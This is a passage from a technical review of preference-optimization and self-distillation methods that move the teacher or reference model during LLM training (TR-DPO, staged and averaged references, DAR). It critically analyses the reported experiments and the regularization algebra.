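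Whether the teacher benefits from following the student also depends on the teacher's purpose. In the multilingual experiments, the initial model already behaved safely in widely used languages, and the aim was to extend that behaviour to others. Following the student could do little to improve the teacher and could weaken the skill it was meant to pass on, and even a rate of 0.01 reduced general ability. In the programming experiments, the student eventually surpassed the initial teacher, so following it could improve the teacher.

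Guo and colleagues argue that keeping the teacher completely frozen between updates matters more than how old it is. In their 100-step comparison, a hard refresh every 50 steps scored 75.5%, against 71.3% for an EMA with nearly the same mean lag. This is limited evidence for the general claim, because only one refresh had affected training by step 100. Scores at the other refresh intervals rose and fell without a pattern (67.3% at 3 steps, 59.6% at 8, 66.9% at 10 and 62.9% at 20). The comparison also has no error ranges.

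In the longer runs, with a refresh every 50 steps, accuracy on chemistry fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero by step 189 and never recovered. Training with this schedule collapsed in all three seeds on both chemistry and biology, but not on physics or tool use. Guo and colleagues trace the chemistry failure to the refresh at step 150, which copied the student while its output was unusually random. Deep Q-networks keep learning through many such copies at fixed intervals, probably because every target also contains an observed reward that pulls the estimates back toward real outcomes. In these runs, the teacher's correction comes mostly from the student's own successful responses, which are rare when the student is failing.

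Their remedy refreshes the teacher only after a minimum wait, and only if the average reward has risen since the last refresh and response lengths look stable. On chemistry, it refreshed the teacher three times in the first 130 steps, then no more, and finished at 80.6%. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218. A teacher frozen from the start reached 72.5%, so a few refreshes helped, provided the student had improved first.

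Zhang and colleagues took that idea further by using a later version of the student as its teacher. They trained the model for 50 updates, froze the result as the teacher, and returned the student to its initial weights. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 27.5% with the ordinary frozen teacher to 41.3%. Part of the gain came from better worked solutions, since the future model also wrote the solutions it was given as a teacher. With the student's solutions instead, accuracy was 34.1%, still well above the ordinary teacher's result. Extra training does not seem to explain the gain, because in a comparison on a larger model with equal total updates, the restarted student reached a higher peak than one that kept training. The future teacher is as stable a target as the initial model, since it stays frozen while the student trains, and it is a better model to learn from.

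## Replacing DPO's fixed reference model with a moving one

Like the teacher in self-distillation, the reference model in DPO is a copy that can follow the trained model, but standard DPO freezes it for the whole run. Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which makes the reference model follow the policy through the soft and hard updates that deep reinforcement learning uses for target networks. They made the same change to two related losses, IPO and KTO, to get TR-IPO and TR-KTO.

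TR-DPO produced some large gains, such as raising Llama 3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. Other settings ruined the model. The best update interval was 512 steps in one set of experiments and 32 in another. It is unclear why the method works, and some of the reported improvements look too large for the change that supposedly caused them.

### Two update rules and three losses

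The soft update applies the EMA rule to the reference model after each training step, with $\alpha$ as the weight on the policy. The hard update copies the policy into the reference model every $\tau$ steps. No gradient flows through the reference model in either case. TR-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO if $\alpha = 0$ in the soft update, or if $\tau$ is larger than the number of training steps in the hard update.

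All three losses depend on the policy's implicit rewards. Let $h$ be the margin between the chosen and rejected implicit rewards in a pair, divided by $\beta$. DPO pushes $h$ up without limit, but its gradient shrinks as $h$ grows. IPO minimizes $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which pushes $h$ toward a fixed target of $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, or 50 at the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the Pythia experiments below. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) scores each response separately. It pushes the implicit reward of a good response above a baseline and that of a bad response below it, where the baseline is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A hard update resets the implicit rewards, $h$ and the KTO baseline to zero, and training starts again from the new reference model.

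The extra computation is small. Training time rose by 4.0% with soft updates and 2.9% with hard updates for DPO, and by at most 7.4% for the other losses. Memory is the larger burden, because a moving reference model's log-probabilities can't be precomputed, so the model must stay loaded throughout training.

### The vanishing-curvature argument

Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that a flattening loss surface makes DPO's drift toward text outside the dataset hard to reverse. They derive the flattening from the second derivative of the loss. Let $s = -\beta h$, so that $\sigma(s)$ is the weight on a pair in DPO's gradient. For one pair, the matrix of second derivatives is

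$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L} = \sigma(s)\,\nabla^2_\theta s + \sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^\top$$

At $s = 0$ the two factors in the second derivative are 0.5 and 0.25. At $s = -3$ both are about 0.05, so the loss surface is nearly flat. Copying the policy into the reference model returns $s$ to zero and restores the curvature.

One difficulty is that the gradient shrinks along with the curvature. A pair at $s = -3$ contributes little gradient, including the gradient that was lowering the probabilities of its responses. Refreshing the reference model makes the gradient larger again but does not change its direction, because the reference model's log-probabilities are constants and affect only the size of the update for any one pair.

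The argument also fits IPO less well. The second derivative of the IPO loss contains the term $2\,\nabla_\theta h\,(\nabla_\theta h)^\top$, which has no factor that shrinks as training succeeds. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect curvature to fall overall. On Llama 3, IPO nevertheless gained more from a moving reference model than DPO did.

One test of the idea used a toy decision process with nine possible action sequences. A small recurrent network first learned to imitate three of the sequences, then trained for 200 epochs on one preference pair made from two of those three. Averaged over 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO with a fixed reference model shifted probability onto the seven sequences outside the pair. With a soft update at $\alpha = 0.6$ or a hard update every 8 steps, the chosen sequence gained probability and the outside sequences lost it. KTO kept its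 probability on the chosen sequence even with a fixed reference model, so this test gives no reason to expect TR-KTO to improve on it.

The toy is a weak test because it has only one pair, so the direction of the gradient doesn't depend on the reference model. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, a fixed-reference run and a moving-reference run would follow the same path through the network's parameters, and the moving-reference run would get further along it. With momentum or adaptive step sizes the paths can differ, but the direction of the gradient still doesn't depend on the reference. The toy runs may therefore show only that continued training gets past a bad stretch.

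When training uses thousands of preference pairs, a moving reference model can produce a different policy than a fixed one, because it changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. With a fixed reference model, the weight shifts toward pairs the policy still gets wrong. Refreshing the reference model often keeps the weights nearly equal.

### Dialogue and summarization with Pythia

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the first large experiments on Pythia, a family of open models, at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They trained the models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset of helpful and harmless responses and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4 compared each moving-reference model with its fixed-reference counterpart on 500 test prompts. All the main results used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$.

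Hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in 15 of the 18 combinations of loss, model size and dataset. Soft updates did so in only 10. The headline gains came from hard updates on summarization with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where TR-DPO won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%, TR-IPO won 52.5% and lost 38.2%, and TR-KTO won 50.8% and lost 35.8%. Soft TR-DPO at the same size lost to ordinary DPO on both datasets.

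The results were uneven, as a sweep over update settings on dialogue with the smallest model shows. Each entry gives the percentage of comparisons won, then the percentage lost; the rest were ties.

| Setting | TR-DPO | TR-IPO | TR-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 40.0 / 37.8 | 40.0 / 35.2 | 11.0 / 78.6 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 38.2 / 36.4 | 42.4 / 33.4 | 13.8 / 75.8 |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 41.4 / 36.0 | 46.2 / 32.8 | 35.8 / 35.2 |
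| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 42.4 / 32.4 | 43.2 / 34.4 | 37.4 / 34.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.7$ | 42.2 / 35.6 | 46.4 / 31.8 | 14.0 / 75.2 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 39.2 / 41.6 | 34.2 / 47.8 | 6.0 / 86.0 |
| $\tau = 64$ | 29.6 / 51.0 | 31.2 / 53.0 | 2.6 / 88.0 |
| $\tau = 128$ | 39.8 / 40.0 | 46.8 / 35.2 | 30.8 / 50.2 |
| $\tau = 512$ | 41.8 / 34.2 | 45.4 / 32.2 | 40.4 / 33.6 |
| $\tau = 1024$ | 42.8 / 34.6 | 43.4 / 35.8 | 11.8 / 79.0 |

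TR-DPO and TR-IPO usually helped a little, except when the reference model followed the policy very closely. TR-KTO lost about 76 to 79% of its comparisons with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3, won about half from 0.4 to 0.6, and lost heavily again at 0.7. The update rate alone probably doesn't explain such large changes.

The last row is even stranger. One pass through the dialogue data takes 1,256 steps at the reported batch size of 128, so with $\tau = 1024$, TR-KTO is identical to ordinary KTO for more than four fifths of the run. Yet it lost 79% of comparisons with ordinary KTO. With $\tau = 512$, training also refreshed the reference model at step 1,024, and the result was good. Some KTO runs probably failed for reasons that had little to do with the reference model, so some of the favourable comparisons may also be partly due to chance.

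### What one late refresh can explain

The large summarization gains raise the same doubt. The summarization dataset has 73,396 pairs, so one epoch lasts about 573 steps. An interval of 512 steps allows only one refresh, 61 steps before the end. The learning rate warmed up for 100 steps and then decayed linearly. If it decayed to zero, it was at 13% of its peak at the refresh, and the remaining steps accounted for about 1.4% of the run's cumulative learning rate.

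Gradients grow after a refresh, but Adam, the optimizer in these runs, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so larger gradients would not produce much larger steps. The two methods are the same algorithm up to step 512, and a lead of 14 or 15 points for TR-IPO and TR-KTO is a lot to attribute to the steps after that. Ordinary variation between training runs seems a more likely explanation, and several fixed-reference runs with different seeds would show how large that variation is.

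The paper contains a hint that it is not small. Gorbatovski and colleagues report the dialogue result for the 2.8-billion-parameter TR-DPO model at $\tau = 512$ twice, with apparently identical settings, but TR-DPO leads by 7.6 points in one table and by 3.0 in the other.

The significance tests do not remove the doubt. On summarization with the smallest model, only 2 of the 12 TR-DPO settings reached the usual threshold of 0.05, with p-values of 0.0488 and 0.0491, while 8 of the 12 lost more comparisons than they won. Both p-values match a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which treats the wins and losses as counts from two separate groups of 500. Both counts come from the same 500 comparisons, so a sign test on the untied comparisons is more suitable, and it gives about 0.11 for both settings. The dialogue results are stronger, at about 0.006 for $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.03 for $\tau = 512$. None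 of these tests accounts for the number of settings tried or for variation between training runs.

Refreshing the reference model also had more time to affect dialogue training. The longer epoch allowed two refreshes at $\tau = 512$, and about 38% of the cumulative learning rate remained after the first. The modest dialogue gains are therefore more believable than the large summarization gains.

### Quality at equal distance from the starting model

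Both a moving reference model and a smaller $\beta$ let the policy move further from its starting point. Lowering $\beta$ is far simpler, so TR-DPO is worth the added complexity only if it does something that a smaller $\beta$ cannot.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on dialogue with the smallest Pythia model. They trained fixed-reference and moving-reference versions of each loss at several values of $\beta$ and measured each trained policy's KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model. GPT-4 scored the policies' responses to 150 provocative prompts on coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness, using a scale from 1 to 10. At low KL divergence, the two versions scored about the same. As the divergence grew, scores began to fall sooner with a fixed reference model, and the moving version reached a higher peak.

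Gorbatovski and colleagues then compared DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ with TR-DPO at $\beta = 0.03$, which ended equally far from the starting model. TR-DPO gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and the rejected responses, so it had probably lost less probability to text unlike anything in the dataset. They conclude that keeping probability from shifting to such text matters more than lowering the probability of the rejected responses.

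This is the best evidence in the paper that lowering $\beta$ is not enough, and response length does not seem to explain the result. GPT-4 judges tend to favour long answers, but TR-DPO models generally produced shorter ones than DPO models at the same KL divergence. The exception was the soft version at $\beta = 0.01$, which started repeating words, so combining a small $\beta$ with a moving reference model can degrade the output. The comparison covers one model size and one dataset, with update settings that had already done well on that dataset.

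The same experiment counts against the curvature argument. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that a small $\beta$ also keeps $\sigma(s)$ close to 0.5, so by their argument DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ should have been well protected from overoptimization. Yet they use that run to illustrate overoptimization. The moving reference model therefore contributed more than a large sigmoid weight.

### General instruction following with Llama 3

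Gorbatovski and colleagues next trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. In the Base setting, they started from a pretrained model fine-tuned on public conversations and used the dataset's own responses. In the Instruct setting, they started from Meta's finished chat model, generated eight new responses to each prompt with it, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both use a GPT-4 model as the judge, but Arena-Hard has harder prompts. The table shows win rates for the fixed reference, soft updates ($\alpha = 0.8$) and hard updates ($\tau = 32$), in that order. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled.

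| Setting and benchmark | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 / 27.3 / 27.7 | 14.4 / 29.5 / 28.1 | 14.2 / 14.7 / 16.5 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9 / 21.3 / 20.2 | 17.8 / 19.4 / 21.1 | 12.5 / 14.9 / 14.3 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 / 43.5 / 42.8 | 35.6 / 43.6 / 42.6 | 33.1 / 37.9 / 41.3 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6 / 34.7 / 32.4 | 30.5 / 33.8 / 34.5 | 26.4 / 29.2 / 30.9 |

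Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from *SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, whose set-up they replicated. Any difference in software, learning rate or chance between the two groups would therefore look like an effect of the reference model. The update settings were also the best for DPO and IPO in a sweep scored on AlpacaEval 2, which inflates the scores on that benchmark. The gains on Arena-Hard are smaller, and several are within its error margins of about two points.

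The sweep still provides better evidence than the headline comparison, because all its moving-reference runs come from one group. An epoch of UltraFeedback lasts about 477 steps, so an interval of 256 steps refreshes the reference only once. TR-DPO scored 20.3% at that interval, 21.7% at 128, 24.3% at 64, 27.7% at 32 and 26.4% at 16. TR-IPO rose from 19.3% at 256 to 28.1% at 32. These steady rises of 7 to 9 points between 256 and 32 are hard to attribute to chance or a borrowed baseline.

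TR-KTO behaved differently again, scoring highest (20.7%) with one refresh at step 256. With a refresh interval of 16, it scored 11.8%, below the 14.2% it scored with a fixed reference.

On Pythia, frequent refreshes hurt TR-DPO. At an interval of $\tau = 64$ steps, it lost 59.6% of summarization comparisons and won 30.4%. On Llama 3, the same interval was among the better ones, so no single interval works well across models and datasets. The interval in steps also understates the difference, since the best settings refreshed the reference model once or twice per run on Pythia and 14 times on Llama 3. Values of $\tau$ below 16 and $\alpha = 0.9$ made both training and generation unstable, and Gorbatovski and colleagues omitted those results from their tables.

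Some of the Instruct gain came with longer answers. TR-DPO with hard updates raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.3 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.5. The improvement in chat did not extend to knowledge and reasoning. On MixEval, which combines many such tests, the Base models averaged 71.2% with a fixed reference model, 71.1% with soft updates and 71.3% with hard ones. The models also remained easy to jailbreak.

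Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the equal-KL comparison only on Pythia. On Llama 3, where the gains are largest and most regular, fixed-reference DPO with a weaker penalty might have matched TR-DPO, especially since repeatedly refreshing the reference also weakens the pull toward the original model.

### Whether so fresh a copy acts as a target network

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting used for Pythia, a softly updated reference model lags the policy by a mean of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = 0.67$ steps, compared with 199 for the target network in Soft Actor-Critic. If TR-DPO updated the reference model at every step, its lag was about 300 times shorter than a typical target network's, and too short to provide a stable target.

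A target network also solves the opposite problem. It slows a moving target, while TR-DPO sets a fixed reference model moving.

The comparison with target networks comes closest to holding for IPO. Its loss trains the policy's log-ratio between the two responses toward the reference model's log-ratio plus $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. When the reference model is a copy of the policy, that target includes the policy's own earlier log-ratio, which is bootstrapping. Unlike value learning, IPO has no discount to shrink this earlier estimate, so each refresh raises the target by another $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. Updating the copy more slowly would delay the growth, but the log-ratio would still have no stable value to converge to.

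In the Llama 3 sweep, the score rose fairly steadily from 17.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 27.3% at $\alpha = 0.8$, but a copy this fresh should also make the choice of $\alpha$ almost irrelevant. Suppose DPO with a fixed reference model widens the margin between the implicit rewards from 0 to 1 over 500 steps, or by 0.002 per step. Measured against a soft copy, the margin settles at 0.002 times the mean lag. That is 0.018 at $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives a sigmoid weight of 0.4955, and 0.0005 at $\alpha = 0.8$, which gives 0.4999. DPO's gradient depends on the reference model only through this weight, so the two runs should produce nearly the same model.

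In the equal-KL experiments, the soft-update models ended at different distances from the starting model as the penalty strength $\beta$ changed. This is unexpected because, with every weight near 0.5, $\beta$ should hardly matter either. It only scales the gradient, and Adam cancels that scaling.

Gorbatovski and colleagues write that they applied the soft update at every optimization step, but their results would make more sense if they applied it only every $N$ steps. If the reference model moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the policy every $N$ steps, it lags the policy by about $N(1-\alpha)/\alpha + N/2$ steps on average. The table compares the two schedules for TR-DPO on Llama 3 Base, using $N = 32$ as an illustration.

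| Update rule | Mean lag, soft updates every step | Mean lag, soft updates every 32 steps | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, $\tau = 16$ | 8 | 8 | 26.4% |
| Hard, $\tau = 32$ | 16 | 16 | 27.7% |
| Soft, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.25 | 24 | 27.3% |
| Hard, $\tau = 64$ | 32 | 32 | 24.3% |
| Soft, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.67 | 37 | 23.0% |
| Hard, $\tau = 128$ | 64 | 64 | 21.7% |
| Soft, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 1.5 | 64 | 19.4% |
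| Hard, $\tau = 256$ | 128 | 128 | 20.3% |
| Soft, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 9 | 304 | 17.2% |

If soft updates ran at every step, lag and score have no sensible relation, since copies with lags of 8 and 9 steps scored 26.4% and 17.2%. If they ran every 32 steps, the results for the two rules fall roughly on one curve, with the best scores at a lag of about 16 to 24 steps. This is circumstantial evidence for the 32-step interval, and it doesn't explain the instability at $\alpha = 0.9$, but anyone who applies the published coefficients at every step may not reproduce the published results.

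The TRL library, a widely used open-source toolkit for preference training, combines the hard and soft updates in this way. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, its TR-DPO option synchronizes the reference model every `ref_model_sync_steps` steps with weight `ref_model_mixup_alpha`. The paper's hard update therefore requires a weight of 1, and its soft update as written requires an interval of 1. Someone who enters both values recommended for Pythia, a weight of 0.6 and an interval of 512, gets neither update. On the summarization data, the reference model would move once, at step 512, and only 60% of the way to the policy.

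According to Mintlify's *dpo trainer* page, a third-party copy of the documentation, the option is off by default and does not work with small trainable adapters or precomputed reference log-probabilities. EasyDeL, a separate training library with settings of the same names, defaults to a weight of 0.9 every 64 steps when synchronization is on. That gives a mean lag of about 39 steps, even though 0.9 is the weight that Gorbatovski and colleagues found unstable.

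### Averaged and staged reference models in later work

A reference model with the lag of a real target network appears in Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*. Their method maps the reasoning in each response as a small graph of claims, rewards coherent graphs, and gives less weight to pairs where the evidence is uncertain. In most experiments the reference model was an EMA that kept 99.5% of its old weights at each step, for a mean lag of 199 steps. They also ran the method with a frozen reference model:

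| Task | Frozen reference | Averaged reference | Calibration error, frozen to averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 62.4% | 62.8% | 0.094 to 0.087 |
| Open question answering | 44.7% | 45.1% | 0.102 to 0.096 |

A gain of 0.4 points on GSM8K is about five more correct answers out of 1,319, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.3 points for a test of that size. The improvement in calibration, meaning how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, is proportionally larger, but neither result is reported with error ranges. The full method beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points on GSM8K, so the moving reference model accounts for little of that gain. Abas and colleagues call the version with a frozen reference model competitive.

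Their result suggests that a slow average, the form closest to a target network, adds little to an offline method that already works. It does not refute the Llama 3 gains, because the set-ups differ too much. Their experiments used $\beta = 2$, far above the values in the Pythia experiments, and a reference copy that updated much more slowly.

Other researchers refresh the reference model between stages of training. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model with rDPO, which scores the model's own responses against a separate checklist for each image and question and builds preference pairs from the scores. They split the pairs into three parts and updated the reference model between parts. The resulting model scored 61.0 on their in-house benchmark, compared with 59.3 for single-stage training.

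Most of the difference came from reasoning, where the staged version scored 51.6 against 48.6. Perception was slightly worse and knowledge was unchanged. The learning rate was constant, so the staged run did not benefit from restarting a decayed schedule, a common confound. However, the benchmark is private and Yu and colleagues give no error ranges, so the 1.7-point gain is only suggestive.

Repeated stages can also pass mistakes from one stage to the next. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model through three rounds of DPO. After each round, the current policy wrote new responses, a reward model sorted them into preference pairs, and Fu and Xue flipped 10% of the labels at random to imitate annotation errors. They compared three reference models for the next round: the latest policy, an equal average of the policies so far, and an average with learned weights.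 GPT-4.1-nano judged the results against the original fine-tuned model.

With the latest policy as the reference model, the win rate rose from 56.8% in the first round to 61.5% in the second, then fell to 59.7% in the third. The equal average reached 63.7% in the third round and the learned average 68.4%. Fu and Xue attribute the fall to label errors that each policy passes on through the reference model. In their runs without flipped labels, the win rate with the latest policy as reference kept rising, from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%, which supports this explanation. But the learned average reached 70.8% on the clean labels, so resistance to noise cannot be its only advantage.

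In Fu and Xue's experiments, an average that included older policies worked better as the reference model than the latest policy did, even though it was staler. On Llama 3, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO did better with fresher reference models until training became unstable. The two results are compatible if updating the reference model helps when the policy has improved and hurts when it has absorbed errors, as with the teachers in self-distillation. However, Fu and Xue did not test keeping the original reference model through all three rounds, so their experiments don't show whether averaging is better than a fixed reference model. They also trained the averaging weights on preference pairs, so the learned average differs from the latest policy both in age and in having extra information about the labels.

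## How a moving reference changes the strength of regularization

Each time training copies the policy into the reference model, the KL penalty resets to zero and no longer counts the distance the policy has already moved. Moving the reference model therefore weakens the penalty, and some of the gains may come from this weakening alone. The size of this effect has an exact formula in an idealized case.

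### Repeated hard updates in the ideal case

With a fixed reward $r$, the exact solution of the penalized objective is the starting model $\pi_0$ reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If this solution becomes the new reference model, the next exact round multiplies by the same factor, and so does every later one:

$$\pi_K \;\propto\; \pi_{K-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \cdots \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{K r/\beta}$$

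Optimizing the same reward for $K$ rounds with a penalty of $\beta$, and resetting the reference to the latest model after each round, has the same solution as a single round with a fixed reference model and a penalty of $\beta/K$. The effective penalty toward the starting model is therefore weaker by a factor of $K$.

Suppose the starting model assigns equal probability to two responses, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. With a fixed reference model, the odds in favour of the better response reach $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, and further training does not change them. After five rounds with hard updates, the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, and they grow with every further round.

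With a fixed reference model, odds of $e^{10}$ would require a reward gap of 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 73% of the time when it is 1. Five exact rounds on the same judgments therefore train the policy as if a mild preference were nearly unanimous.

### What one offline epoch leaves out

The derivation assumes that the reward is the same in every round. In one epoch of offline training, each preference pair appears once, so the model learns from different pairs in each round. The exponent is then $\sum_k r_k/\beta$, where $r_k$ is the reward learned in round $k$. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives a cumulative reward of this kind for training in stages. If a round's pairs carry no information about a prompt, that round does not change the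 odds between the prompt's responses.

It also assumes that each round reaches its optimum. The best hard-update interval for TR-DPO on Llama 3 was 32 steps. At the illustrative rate used earlier, where the margin between implicit rewards grows by 0.002 per step, a 32-step round ends at a margin of 0.064, whereas the exact solution for a reward gap of 1 has a margin of 1. Fifteen such rounds, about one epoch, would move the policy about as far as one exact round. Fourteen refreshes in an epoch may therefore weaken the penalty by much less than a factor of 15.

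DPO has no optimum on clean labels. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) show in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* that, in a model of training on one pair of responses, the log-odds keep growing roughly as the logarithm of training time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed, growth stops at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 27% of labels reversed and $\beta = 0.5$, this limit is about 2, the fixed-reference value in the example. Disagreement among annotators therefore limits how far DPO moves the policy from the current reference model, but each refresh of the reference allows the same movement again.

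Finally, the formula fixes the odds between all possible responses, while the DPO loss constrains only the odds between the two responses in each pair. The factor of $K$ therefore describes iterated training more accurately than refreshes within an epoch, because each round of iterated training is long and often uses new responses.

### Penalizing distance from two models

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, let the reference model move without giving up the starting model. Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), splits the penalty between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the current model $\pi_t$, which is also the sampling model for the next update:

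$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\big] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the current model's average reward on the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the share of the penalty that goes to the starting model. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the soft-update rate $\alpha$ of earlier sections.

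He and colleagues prove that the two penalties equal one penalty toward a blend of the two models. Both KL terms are averages over responses from $\pi$, so their sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi - \alpha\log\pi_0 - (1-\alpha)\log\pi_t\big]$$

The last two terms are the logarithm of $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. Dividing this product by its sum over all responses, $C(x)$, gives a distribution $\tilde\pi$, and the expression becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi) - \log C(x)$. Since $C(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the penalty toward $\tilde\pi$ affects the solution. The log-probabilities of $\tilde\pi$ are a weighted average of those of the two models, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof requires both KL terms to run in the same direction, because the logarithms would not combine if the second were reversed, as it is in the original trust-region method.

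The exact solution for each round follows as before:

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$$

Let $L_t$ be the change since the start in the log-odds between two responses, and $\Delta A$ the gap between their advantages. Then

$$L_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)L_t + \frac{\Delta A}{\beta}, \qquad L_t = \frac{\Delta A}{\alpha\beta}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)$$

If the advantage gap stays fixed, the log-odds approach $\Delta A/(\alpha\beta)$, the same value that training with a fixed reference model and a penalty of $\alpha\beta$ would give. Once the policy stops moving, it coincides with the current model, so the second penalty has no effect and only the penalty toward the starting model, with coefficient $\alpha\beta$, remains. The table shows the odds in the running example.

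| Exact rounds | Fixed reference | Hard update each round | Two penalties, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e^2$ (7) | $e^2$ (7) | $e^2$ (7) |
| 2 | $e^2$ (7) | $e^4$ (55) | $e^3$ (20) |
| 5 | $e^2$ (7) | $e^{10}$ (22,000) | $e^{3.9}$ (48) |
| Limit | $e^2$ (7) | None | $e^4$ (55) |

The method makes a hard update every round at $\alpha = 0$ and keeps the reference model fixed at $\alpha = 1$. For values in between, the final policy stays within a bounded distance of the starting policy, but it is further away than a fixed reference model with the same $\beta$ would allow.

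*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a penalty for leaving the current model while keeping the penalty for leaving the starting model at full strength. The same algebra again gives a blended reference model, but with a larger total penalty. If the example kept $\beta = 0.5$ for the starting model and added an equal penalty for leaving the current one, the odds would approach $e^2$ instead of $e^4$, in smaller steps. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an update of the same form, in which the learning rate sets the strength of the pull toward the current model. With fixed action values, the learning rate affects how quickly the policy reaches its limit but not the limit itself.

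### Experiments with two penalties

He et al. first added the second penalty to PPO. They trained Qwen2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, using rewards from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and compared the results on 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | Win rate over starting model | Win rate over standard PPO | Penalty toward start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 80.9% | – | 0.03 |
| PPO with two penalties | 88.4% | 58.5% | 0.006 |
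| PPO with two penalties and clipping | 90.4% | 60.4% | 0.009 |

The last column is $\beta$ for standard PPO and $\alpha\beta$ for the other two. Both dual-penalty versions had a much weaker penalty toward the starting model. They also used three times the learning rate and one pass over each batch of responses instead of four. The search for good settings covered 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each dual-penalty version and five values of $\beta$ for standard PPO. PPO's search included 0.01, close to the effective values in the other two rows, so a weaker penalty alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but the learning rate and the number of passes could.

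The clipped version's result is especially hard to attribute to the second penalty, because $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$ leave a coefficient of only 0.001 on distance from the current model. This setup is close to ordinary PPO with a small penalty and a higher learning rate. The two dual-penalty versions also differ in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the two-point gain between them does not isolate the effect of clipping, which RLHF ablations have tested more directly. The model that supplied the rewards also served as the judge, so these win rates could miss overoptimization against its preferences.

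DAR itself replaces PPO with weighted supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, and training raises the log-probability of each in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become more likely since the start of training, and the second increases the weight of good ones. DAR beat the starting model in 92.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. The best baseline was GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others to the same prompt, at 85.2%. Most of the difference came from summarization, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. The two were practically tied on harmlessness.

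The objective alone does not account for these results, because the reward collapsed during training when He and colleagues optimized the same dual-penalty objective with an ordinary policy gradient. DAR also departs from the exact solution in some details. It caps each response's weight at 20. With the main setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a response whose probability hasn't changed since the start of training reaches that cap when it is only 0.15 standard deviations above average. DAR also divides advantages by their standard deviation in the batch, so the difference between two responses' advantages can change during training even if their rewards don't.

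On HelpSteer2, a dataset of general instructions, He and colleagues used $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the values in the running example. DAR's length-controlled win rate over the starting model was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO, another policy-gradient method, and 50.5% for GRPO. DAR's answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's. The gains were much smaller than in the main experiments, though this run started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

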